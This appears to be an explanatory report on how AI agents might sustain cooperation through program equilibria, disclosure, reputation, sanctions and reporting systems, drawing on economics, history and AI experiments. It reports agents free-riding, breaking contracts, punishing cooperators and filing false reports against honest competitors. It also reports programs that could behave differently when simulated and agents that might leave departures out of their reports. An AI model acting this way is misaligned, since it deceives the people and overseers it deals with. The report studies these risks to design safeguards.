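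Programs that rely on proofs may not be practical for today's agents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Agents can still run such a network and see what it does. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Two such programs simulate each other in turn until one simulation happens to cooperate unconditionally, and the others in the chain then copy that choice.

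An opponent that cooperates with probability p against this program gets

1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε),

so full cooperation is the best response if ε is below 1/2. At ε = 0.01, a program that always defects gets 1.02 instead of 2. The price of a small ε is computing time, since two copies run an average of 99 nested simulations before stopping. Programs of the two kinds also work together. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) covers pairs in which one program uses proofs and the other simulation. A proof-based program can establish that the simulator will cooperate if it does, because the simulator copies it.

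Simulation becomes much harder with three or more players. If each program simulates two others, the number of simulations grows faster than they finish. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which coordinates how deep the simulations go. They proved that without shared randomness, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that exact-copy programs can. One reason is that a player might defect only occasionally. Two others who simulate that player separately may not both catch the defection, so they can't coordinate a punishment that requires both of them.

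Program games need no outside enforcer, but they require each firm to expose its agent's code. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, add that a firm must show that the code it shared is the code that governs its agent. They also note that a program must not be able to detect that it is being simulated, or it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real deal. In Filan's (2026) interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld said that parties usually won't see each other's full code and may have good reasons not to want to see it. He suggested studying cases of partial information, such as when a firm knows the other agent's prompt but not its model's weights.

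### Agreed penalties and threats

By the definition used here, a penalty that a firm accepted in advance is not coercion. The payoffs give some support for this. Tewolde and colleagues' contracts and mediators leave every player free to act as it would have without them. A retailer that refuses the contract can still defect and get at least 1, which is what it would have expected without the offer, so the offer is not a threat to make it worse off.

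This reasoning applies to the moment of signing. A firm that later regrets the contract may pay only because a court would otherwise seize its money, which is force even though the firm agreed to the penalty. A deposit mostly avoids this problem because the firm hands over the money while it is still free to walk away. If an agent accepts a penalty without its principal's authority, the principal bears a loss it did not consent to.

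Commitment devices can also make threats more credible. Tennenholtz proved that program games can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. As in repeated dealings, these include unfair outcomes in which the supplier always works carefully while the retailer cheats on almost half of its payments. However, the retailer threatens only to stop cooperating, which is close to refusing to deal.

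In other games, the worst punishment may be an attack. If one firm could damage another's systems, the same theorem would allow an equilibrium in which the second firm pays the first not to attack, which is coercion. Whether a commitment device is coercive therefore depends on what happens to a party that refuses to take part.

### The cost of secrecy in bargaining

So far, both firms have known the payoffs. In practice, the supplier knows its costs and the retailer knows what the translations are worth to it, and each has a reason to misstate its figure to get a better price.

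Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that this problem has no complete solution. Their theorem applies when the seller's cost and the buyer's value are private, independent of each other, and spread over overlapping ranges, so that neither side knows whether a deal is worthwhile. No bargaining procedure can then guarantee all four of these conditions: the two sides trade exactly when the value exceeds the cost, honesty is each side's best policy, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and the procedure needs no outside money.

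Roughly, a procedure that always produces the right trades can remove the supplier's reason to exaggerate its cost only by giving the supplier the whole gain from the deal. For the same reason, it has to give the retailer the whole gain too. The deal produces that gain only once, so someone else would have to pay the difference.

For example, suppose the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anywhere from €0 to €1,000. If both firms knew both figures, they would trade in half of all meetings, and their combined gain would average €167 per meeting. If each firm knows only its own figure, even the best procedure allows a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least €250. The average gain then falls to about €141, which is 16% less than if both firms knew both figures.

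A binding contract doesn't remove this loss if its terms depend on unverified claims. DiGiovanni and Clifton explain that the commitment devices in earlier work by Forges (2013) could sustain only outcomes in which no player would prefer to lie about its private information.

Proving the figures would solve the problem of lying, but it could leave the supplier with almost no profit. If the supplier proves that its cost is €300, the retailer may offer €301. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies similar settings, where a party that reveals everything gets terms it is barely willing to accept. In some equilibria, a party does worse when it can prove facts than when it can't.

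### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution lets each party make its disclosure conditional on the others' commitments. Each party submits a device that inspects the other devices. If all the parties have committed to reveal their information and carry out an agreed plan, each device reveals its owner's information and does its part of the plan. If one party submits a different device, the other devices reveal nothing to that party and punish it.

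For instance, the two firms could agree to prove their figures and trade at the midpoint whenever the retailer's value exceeds the supplier's cost. A supplier with a cost of €300 and a retailer with a value of €400 would then trade at €350. If the figures were private, the €100 gap would be too small for even the best procedure to allow a trade. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that each party expects to be at least as good as being punished, including every efficient outcome. Lying is no longer a concern because the devices act only on proven facts.

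Their main example is a territorial dispute between two countries. Country 2 may have a strong army, which would justify a larger share of the territory, but country 1 doesn't know whether it does and may offer too little, which leads to war. Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also learn which of two locations is its weak point. Country 1 would launch a sneak attack if it knew the location, but would not risk one on a guess. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the countries go to war. With conditional disclosure, country 2 can make letting the inspectors in conditional on country 1 having already committed to divide the territory fairly and not attack.

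DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a program to do this, based on Oesterheld's simulation method. It is slightly exploitable. If each program cooperates unconditionally with probability 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. Another problem is that the program's code might contain the information its owner wants to protect. They suggest keeping strategy and private data in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything.

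These are strong assumptions, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current AI systems do not meet them. Developers who work independently may produce agents that can't verify each other's commitments. Some facts are also hard to prove by any means. A supplier can show its invoices, but a retailer has no document that establishes the most it would pay. The parties also still have to choose among many efficient plans. For example, a price of €310 would have been as efficient as €350.

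### When silence counts as bad news

Once facts are easy to prove, withholding them can put a party at a disadvantage. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed how this happens through a process called unravelling.

Suppose suppliers have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can prove its score at no cost. If nobody disclosed, buyers would assume an average of 50, so every supplier above 50 has a reason to prove its score. Buyers then infer that the silent suppliers average 25, so those above 25 disclose as well. This continues until every supplier except the worst has a reason to disclose, and buyers treat any silent supplier as the worst.

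A good supplier that values its privacy has to give it up or accept a price meant for a bad one, even though no one forces it to disclose and a buyer that doubts a silent supplier isn't threatening it. If agents faced the same choice about their logs, a market could end up with nearly complete disclosure even though every disclosure was formally voluntary.

DiGiovanni and Clifton list several of the circumstances in which unravelling stops early. One is that disclosure is costly. If proving a score costs the equivalent of 5 points, suppliers scoring below 10 stay silent. Another is that buyers don't know whether a silent supplier can prove its score. If half of all suppliers have no means of proof, the others can hide any score below about 41. If only one in ten lacks the means, the threshold falls to about 24. Cheap and widely available cryptographic proofs would therefore put more pressure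 on agents to disclose. Proofs that reveal only a single fact could also remove a legitimate reason for silence, such as country 2's wish to hide its weak point.

Selective disclosure can also hurt the party that uses it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that commits to one public test but can then run more tests in private and reveal only the results it likes. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender could run, and the sender would be tempted to use them, the sender does worse than if it could commit to revealing no other results. An AI agent that can easily test itself thousands of times may often face this problem. If its scores varied at random between 0 and 100, the best of ten would average 91, so a buyer that sees one excellent result has reason to ask how many tests the agent ran.

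## Evidence from human communities and experiments with people

Merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean had much the same problem as the retailer and the translation company. A merchant in Cairo who shipped goods to Sicily needed a representative there to sell them, but he couldn't see what price that person got, and a court in Cairo couldn't easily find out either. The best available evidence on whether cooperation can last outside a model comes from how merchants, farmers and fishers handled such problems, although historians disagree about some of the most famous cases.

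### Medieval traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants whose letters survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) concluded from these letters that the traders formed a coalition. Members shared news of cheating, and all of them refused to hire a representative who had cheated any one of them.

Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, modelled the coalition and argued that self-interest is enough to make a merchant join a boycott on behalf of someone else. Suppose a representative could steal goods worth 10 on any voyage and has a 0.9 chance of another voyage after each one. If he has a clean record, he can expect ten voyages, so pay of 1 per voyage is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat can expect work only from his current employer. If that job has a one in five chance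 of ending after each voyage for unrelated reasons, he can expect fewer than four voyages and needs pay of 2.8 to stay honest. Merchants therefore avoid known cheats because keeping them honest costs more.

The reasoning weakens if replacing a representative is expensive and few merchants hear about a theft. The victim may then prefer to keep the thief, and representatives who expect this will steal.

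Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) rejected Greif's history in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argued that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with their representatives. In their account, some traders belonged to a web of trusted associates, but it had no clear membership and didn't exclude outsiders. Greif replied in *The Maghribi traders* that he had always acknowledged the use of courts, and he disputed each of their empirical claims. His earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), argued that courts played only a marginal role in keeping representatives honest.

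Reason's *Trading on Reputation* describes one of the letters, in which a trader in Sicily complained that an associate in Egypt had failed to pay two of his creditors, who were now writing to people all around the Mediterranean to condemn him. The letter shows that bad news travelled far and that traders feared it, but not that anyone organised a boycott. Both sides accept that reputation mattered but disagree about how much it could do without courts behind it, which is also the important question for AI agents.

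Letters may be enough for a small group whose members know each other. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how a large community could keep trade honest without everyone knowing everything about everyone else. In their model, a trader pays a judge a small fee before each deal to learn whether the other party has an unpaid judgment. Only a trader who has asked can bring a complaint later. If the judge finds that someone cheated, he awards damages. He cannot force payment, but he records any failure to pay, and other traders then stop cooperating with the debtor.

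With the payoffs used earlier, a δ of 0.9 and a fee of 0.1, a trader in good standing expects nine more deals worth 1.9 each. With an unpaid judgment against him, he would get only 1 from each. He would therefore lose 8.1 by not paying, so he will pay any award smaller than that. Since an award above 1 is enough to make cheating unprofitable, the judge can choose any amount between 1 and 8.1 that also covers the victim's cost of complaining. As Milgrom and colleagues point out, the system has to give people reasons to check records, report cheats and pay judgments, as well as to behave honestly, since each of these can be costly to the person who does it.

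This needs far less information than total surveillance, because the judge only keeps a list of unpaid judgments and hears evidence about disputed deals. The judge holds a hearing before adding an entry, so a retailer that withheld payment from a cheat won't necessarily look like a cheat too.

Milgrom and colleagues offered the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century, as a historical example of their model. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. If they are right, the model is still sound, but its best-known historical example does not support it.

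### Neighbours and shared resources

Ranchers in Shasta County, California, had access to modern courts but mostly ignored them. Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, studied how they handled cattle that strayed onto a neighbour's land. The law differed within the county. *Your Book Review Order Without Law* explains that in "closed range" the owner had to fence his cattle in and was strictly liable for any damage. In "open range", he was usually not liable. In both areas, neighbours followed the norm that the owner of the cattle should put things right.

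The economist Ronald Coase had argued that liability rules don't affect how people use resources if bargaining is easy. Liability rules made little difference in Shasta County either, but Ellickson gave the opposite explanation. In his view, people didn't bother with the law because it was too much trouble to learn and use.

Neighbours kept rough mental accounts of favours owed and gossiped about anyone who fell too far behind. If that failed, some threatened to kill the trespassing animals, and a few killed them. That is coercion by the definition used here, even though the state had no part in it. The gossip worked partly because ranchers expected to live next to each other for decades. Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law* objects that Ellickson never explained where such norms come from or why they tend to be efficient. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping that a new marketplace of agents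 will develop good norms by itself.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations with others that had failed. She identified eight "design principles" in the systems that lasted. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, these are usually absent in those that failed.

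*Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists both monitoring and punishment. Monitors, who are the users themselves or are at least partly accountable to them, actively check the resource and the users' behaviour. People who break the rules are likely to face graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Users also have quick access to cheap local ways of resolving conflicts. Ostrom's work is therefore evidence that communities can cooperate without an outside enforcer in charge, but it doesn't show that they can do without monitoring or sanctions.

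Good rules can make monitoring take very little effort. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. A fisher who took someone else's spot would meet the person entitled to it, who had a strong reason to show up and object. In some Japanese villages, people who broke the rules of the common forest paid the patrols a small fine in cash or sake. Farmers around Valencia settled irrigation disputes at a water court that met every week outside the cathedral.

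Ostrom thought force was a poor substitute for trust. In an interview reported in Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom's revolutionary ideas halt climate change* (2014), she said that people who don't trust each other won't cooperate "unless immediately facing a gun", however much force someone threatens. But governments still played a part in her cases. Another of her principles is that governments respect the users' right to organise, and some of the communities could call on officials for help. Because she drew the principles from case studies, it is hard to tell which of them led to cooperation.

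### Experiments with punishment

Experiments can isolate the effect of sanctions. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that people punish free-riders heavily even when punishing costs them money and brings no material benefit. The further someone's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished them.

In 2002 the same researchers tested whether people would do this for strangers. In their experiment, 240 students played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 money units, and every unit a player contributed paid 0.4 units to each member of the group. After seeing the contributions, a player could spend 1 unit to take 3 from another member. The groups changed every round so that no two players met twice, and a punisher could not gain if the target contributed more later. A selfish player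 would never punish under these rules, but 84% of the students punished at least once. Cooperation flourished when players could punish each other and broke down when they couldn't. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment mainly to anger at free-riders.

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let 84 participants choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a community where members could reward and punish each other and one where they could not. The participants played in seven groups of twelve. Only 37% chose the sanctioning community in the first round, and in the early rounds its members punished each other often and earned less than players in the other community. By the last round, 93% had joined the sanctioning community. Its members contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other community, and earned 51 tokens, compared with 42.

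*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports an exact repetition of the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64% chose sanctions in the final round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the community with sanctions did not earn significantly more than the one without. People who could leave at any time still came to prefer a community that could fine them, which is relevant to the distinction between agreed penalties and coercion.

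People sometimes punish cooperators too. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a ten-round game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, using fixed groups of four and the same costs of punishment as in the 2002 study. In some cities, players punished those who had contributed at least as much as they had just as harshly as they punished free-riders. Revenge is a likely explanation, since players who received more punishment in one round punished cooperators more in the next. Players didn't know who had punished them, so any who wanted revenge had to guess whom to target.

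| City | Average contribution without punishment (of 20) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. The more a city's players punished cooperators, the less they cooperated, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Players punished cooperators more harshly in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that informal sanctions and formal law enforcement are complements, not substitutes. This weakens the case for replacing courts with peer sanctions, although the study compares countries and can't show that better courts would cause people to punish more fairly.

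Letting judges decide on sanctions may help. When they did so in a later experiment by Fehr and a colleague, punishment of cooperators almost disappeared. But a judge can't fix a bad rule. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, players contributed more when others could punish them, even though contributing made the whole group poorer.

One of the largest experiments to date suggests that peer punishment does slightly more harm than good on average. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, length and the cost of punishing. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But once the cost of the fines was included, groups with punishment captured 63% of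 the possible gain from cooperating, compared with 71% for groups without it. The difference was smaller in the second wave, 68% compared with 72%, and could have been due to chance.

The effect of punishment varied widely around the average, from a 44% drop in this measure of welfare to a 43% rise, depending on the conditions. The best predictor of the effect was whether players could talk to each other, which also influenced how much a longer game helped. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had found something similar in a game about a shared resource. Groups did best when they could talk and had chosen their own sanctions, while punishment without discussion achieved little after subtracting what players paid to punish.

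In the studies by Gürerk, Herrmann and their colleagues, the computer showed each player exactly what everyone else in the group had contributed. This record was only one figure per player per round, but it was always accurate. A retailer judging 10,000 translations has no record this reliable, and the earlier calculations showed how much damage false alarms can do. So these experiments probably overstate how well peer punishment would work in a deal like the retailer's.

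### When control and transparency backfire

Falk and Kosfeld (2006) used a game to study how people respond to control. One player, acting as an employee, had 120 points and decided how many to give to an employer, who received double that number. The employer could require a minimum transfer or leave the choice entirely to the employee. Employees gave an average of about 17.5 points when the employer imposed a minimum of 10, and about 23 when the employer chose not to impose it. The minimum prevented the lowest transfers, but many employees apparently took it as a sign of distrust and gave less than they otherwise would have.

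Setting a minimum seems to do less harm when people consent to it. Kessler and Leider (2012) found that a minimum often did not lower effort when both sides had agreed to it, so the same rule can have different effects depending on who chose it.

Muthukrishna and colleagues (2017) studied cooperation when the enforcer can be bribed. In their game, one member of the group is a leader who can punish the others. The other players can contribute to the public pool, keep their money or offer some of it to the leader, who can accept the bribe and punish anyone. Allowing bribes reduced contributions by 25%. Giving the leader more power to punish reduced them further, although strong enforcers usually increase cooperation in games without bribery.

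The researchers then tried transparency, letting players see more of what the leader did. This helped in some conditions, but it reduced contributions even further when the leader was weak and the public pool paid poorly. A plausible reason is that players who see others bribing their way out of trouble learn that bribery is normal and that nobody can stop it. Bribery is also a risk in the law merchant model, because a private judge whose records decide who can trade is an obvious person to bribe.

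Bernstein (2012) found that observation by managers reduced output at a mobile phone factory in southern China. The factory had an open floor where managers could see every production line. Students whom Bernstein placed among the workers discovered that the workers knew faster ways to do the job but hid them when a manager came near, because hiding them was easier than explaining them. Bernstein then had curtains hung around four of the 32 lines, and output on those lines rose by 10 to 15% over the following months.

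Four lines in one factory is a small sample. The curtains also blocked only some observation, since workers on a line could still see each other and managers still measured output and defects. The finding supports checking results while leaving working methods private. For example, the retailer might inspect finished translations without asking for the drafts.

### Applying this evidence to software agents

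Some of these results depend on feelings that software agents probably lack, or at least can't be relied on to have. If anger is what makes people punish strangers at their own expense, an agent that simply maximises its principal's earnings won't do it. Each agent would leave punishment to others, and free-riders would go unpunished. The same agent would also have no desire for revenge, so cooperators might be punished less than they were in Athens. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that punishment may have changed behaviour more in some cities because people there felt more ashamed when punished for giving too little. If an agent feels no shame, the fine alone has to be large enough to deter it. But language models learn from human writing and may imitate anger or revenge without feeling either, so we can't be sure from human studies how they will behave.

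Agents can be copied, which is a more basic problem. A disgraced Maghribi trader could not easily take on a new identity, and a Shasta rancher could not abandon his land and settle nearby under a new name. Ostrom's communities had clear rules about who was a member. The evidence from these places therefore applies best to agents whose names are tied to principals that others can identify and exclude. In the Gürerk experiment, players appeared in a random order each round, so nobody could follow an individual over time. Sanctions still worked because a fine reached the player immediately. Each person also had only one seat in the laboratory, so nobody could escape a fine by opening another account. Among agents, the closest equivalent to such a fine is a deposit paid in advance.

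Other mechanisms rely only on incentives and could work better among agents than among people. An agent can search a register of unpaid judgments in less than a second and may need almost no effort to file a complaint, so the fees in the law merchant model could be tiny. Judges would then face far more complaints, including dishonest ones, and might need to charge for filing. Agents can also read the law with little effort, which removes one of the reasons Shasta's ranchers ignored it, although courts would be no faster for agents than for people.

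The findings on control are harder to apply to AI agents. A minimum standard can't offend an agent's pride, but the people who run the agent might resent a marketplace that demanded all its logs, and go elsewhere. Bernstein's workers hid good methods because using them openly caused trouble, and agents could do the same without feeling embarrassed. If a principal penalises every departure from the approved procedure, its agent may learn in training to avoid useful departures or to leave them out of its reports.

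## Experiments comparing ways to sustain cooperation among AI agents

Studies of humans don't show how language models behave in the same situations, but researchers can test the models directly. The broadest comparison so far is CoopEval, the set of tests that supplied the payoffs for the translation deal. In it, Tewolde and colleagues kept the models and games fixed and changed only the mechanism, the arrangement meant to make cooperation worthwhile.

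They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The six models played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and whoever named it takes another $2 from the other player. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the return. They prompted each model to maximise its own points.

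Under repetition, the same agents kept playing with a continuation probability δ of 0.8 and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, each agent met new partners every round and saw their recent moves. A longer version of the record also showed how those partners' earlier partners had behaved, and so on. For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and all the agents voted on the proposals. Each agent then decided whether to use the winning one.

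The scores below come from more than 50,000 decisions. On this scale, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | not calculated |
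| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, often cooperated.

In theory, every mechanism could have reached 1. Tewolde and colleagues proved that if all players prefer an outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, then mediation and contracts each have an equilibrium that produces that outcome. Repetition and the longer reputation record do too, if δ is high enough. The differences in the table therefore depend on how well the models used each mechanism.

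The models used reputation badly. A longer record should help, because it shows whether a past defection was punishment for cheating, but the models did worse with it. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Lowering δ tended to increase cooperation under reputation, contrary to the theory's prediction. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the agents may have struggled because they had no way to agree on what a record meant, and he warns that other versions of each mechanism could produce a different ranking.

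The last column of the table shows what would happen if users kept switching to models that earned more. The calculation starts with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increases the share of those that earn more than average. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o dies out because the others exploit it. With repetition, the score rises to 0.99, close to the scores for mediation and contracts. This is encouraging, but no new model could enter during the calculation, so someone might still be able to build an agent that exploits the survivors.

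### Who enforces the agreement

Mediation and contracts scored highest partly because enforcement was free and never failed. The game software carried out the mediator's announced rule and transferred contract payments automatically. No agent could withhold a payment, bribe the mediator or dispute what had happened. Real firms would need a deposit, an escrow account or a court, and someone would have to judge whether the translations were careless.

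With repetition, an agent that defected risked only that its partner would stop cooperating, so any cooperation needed no outside enforcer. The scores for repetition are therefore CoopEval's most direct evidence that AI agents can cooperate without coercion. But the software showed each agent its partner's recent moves without error, which a retailer checking translations can't expect. Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition worked about equally well in the prisoner's dilemma with a δ of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. All three values are above the threshold of 0.5 calculated earlier, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would stop cooperating below it.

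Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56, partly because it was sometimes too generous, and GPT-4o averaged 0.45. A firm whose agent signs bad contracts could lose out under a mechanism that makes agents better off on average.

### A simulated market

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested mechanisms in a setting closer to commerce. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 programs that always cheated, bringing the total to 34 traders.

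| Mechanism | Average total earnings of honest agents |
|---|---|
| A mediator that guarantees delivery by both sides | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop partners and choose new ones, with public ratings | 1,352 |
| A regulator that watches all trades, fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| Conversation and memory only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public ratings alone | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 852 |
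| Costly punishment by other agents | 685 |

Agents in every version of the market could talk to each other and remember how past partners had behaved. With no other protection, honest agents earned only 11% less in the last 50 rounds, when almost half the traders were cheats, than in the first 50, when none were. This fits CoopEval's finding that repeated interaction can do much to sustain cooperation.

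Contracts did far worse than in CoopEval. Agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each trade, and they completed only about a fifth as many trades as they did with conversation and memory alone. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Mediation required a single decision, and it prevented all cheating when both sides used it. But the mediator only had to swap countable goods, which is much easier than ensuring careful work.

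The regulator monitored every trade and could impose penalties without the agents' consent, which comes close to total surveillance with coercive enforcement. Honest agents earned only 7% more under it than with conversation and memory alone, and less than when they could choose their partners. But Ng and Shen ran each version only once. When they later tested attacks on the mediated market, a crude attack appeared to raise honest agents' earnings by 14%, so differences of that size may be due to chance. These results give no sign that total surveillance outperforms voluntary arrangements, but there are too few runs to rule it out.

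### Punishment by peers

Costly punishment came last in Ng and Shen's market, and other experiments also suggest that language models use it poorly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same choice Gürerk and colleagues had given people, between joining a group that allowed rewards and punishments and joining one that did not. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds, and in each round every agent had 20 tokens to contribute or keep. The prompt explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

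The researchers counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. The four traditional models, which answer without extended reasoning, never free-rode. Among the models trained to reason, o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%, but o3-mini on its medium setting never did. The average contribution was 18.7 tokens for Llama-3.3-70B, a traditional model, and 5.4 for o1-mini. The explanations o1-mini generated included explicit statements that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

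To sustain cooperation, people punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every successful model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward moved one token from the giver to the recipient, while a punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target. Unlike punishments, rewards therefore left the group's total unchanged, but it's unclear whether they would deter a determined free-rider.

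All these models are now old, and later results give little support to the link between reasoning and free-riding. CoopEval's newer models defected in single games with or without reasoning. However, unlike the earlier prompts, CoopEval's prompt told the models to maximise their own points.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model play the game used by Herrmann and colleagues. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the models' contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

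Three of the models punished high contributors more than low ones. Revenge was probably not the reason, because being punished in one round had almost no relation to punishing others in the next, and two of the three targeted high contributors even in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. An agent may therefore punish cooperators even if it has no desire for revenge. The largest model did target low contributors, so stronger models might punish more sensibly. Teo's software counted answers it couldn't read as no punishment, so the models may have punished more than the figures show.

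In Ng and Shen's market, agents could pay 1 to fine anyone 3. In the first 50 rounds, before any of the programmed cheats arrived, honest agents earned 41% less than they did with only conversation and memory. The fines probably destroyed some of the gains from trade. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to agents leaving punishment to others, but that alone should have left earnings close to the level without punishment.

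A group could instead let one leader impose fines, but members might then bribe the leader, a problem that *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) examines.

### False reports and how to limit them

Agents can also report rule-breakers and leave the penalty to the platform. The platform then examines only the reported agents, which requires much less monitoring than watching everything. But an agent might report an honest competitor to get rid of it.

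*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied this danger in three simulated settings. Agents wrote social media posts to sell products, competed as chatbots for users' approval, or caught fish from a shared lake. Each setting had rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing afterward.

Half the agents in each simulation were prone to misbehave. In some runs, the researchers had fine-tuned these agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. In others, they prompted the agents to win at all costs, and sometimes also encouraged them to misuse the reporting system.

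In the first version, a single report was enough to remove an agent. The fine-tuned agents broke the rules more often than the others and filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to do so. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the platform removed honest agents almost as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishing setting, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Removing an agent that overfished left more fish for the others, so even a selfish agent had a reason to report accurately.

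Ye and Steinhardt then improved the system in steps:

1. A small language model checks the reported agent's recent actions and removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation. This stops many false reports, but a reporter whose claim fails can try again at no cost.
2. The platform removes any agent whose report fails the check. This deters false reports but punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate lie.
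3. The platform gives each agent a reliability score based on its past reports. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused agent, and the platform checks that agent only when the total reaches a threshold.
4. False reports lower the score more than accurate ones raise it, and each further false report costs more than the last.

In step 3, an agent with *v* accurate and *f* false reports has a reliability of

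(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3, which is also the threshold for a check, so a single report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. But an agent can keep a decent score by mixing true reports with false ones. To counter this, Step 4 replaces *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), where *k* sets the size of the penalty. The table shows the effect for *k* = 3.

| Accurate reports | False reports | Reliability, step 3 | Reliability, step 4 |
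|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

Once an agent has made ten accurate and ten false reports, two more are enough to trigger a check under step 3, compared with ten under step 4. The agent stays in the market but loses its influence over which other agents stay.

The best system wrongly removed honest agents at half the rate of the original while catching the same share of rule-breakers. Ye and Steinhardt also scored each system on how well it separated honest agents from rule-breakers, with 1 meaning no better than removing agents at random. Across 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, escalating penalties scored between 1.8 and 4.5 and came first or second in 11. The original system scored below 1 in five combinations.

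Removing false reporters outright, as in step 2, worked best when prompts encouraged agents to abuse the system, scoring as high as 6.8. But it scored 0.7 against fine-tuned agents in the chatbot setting, worse than random removal. Escalating penalties would be safer for a platform that doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect.

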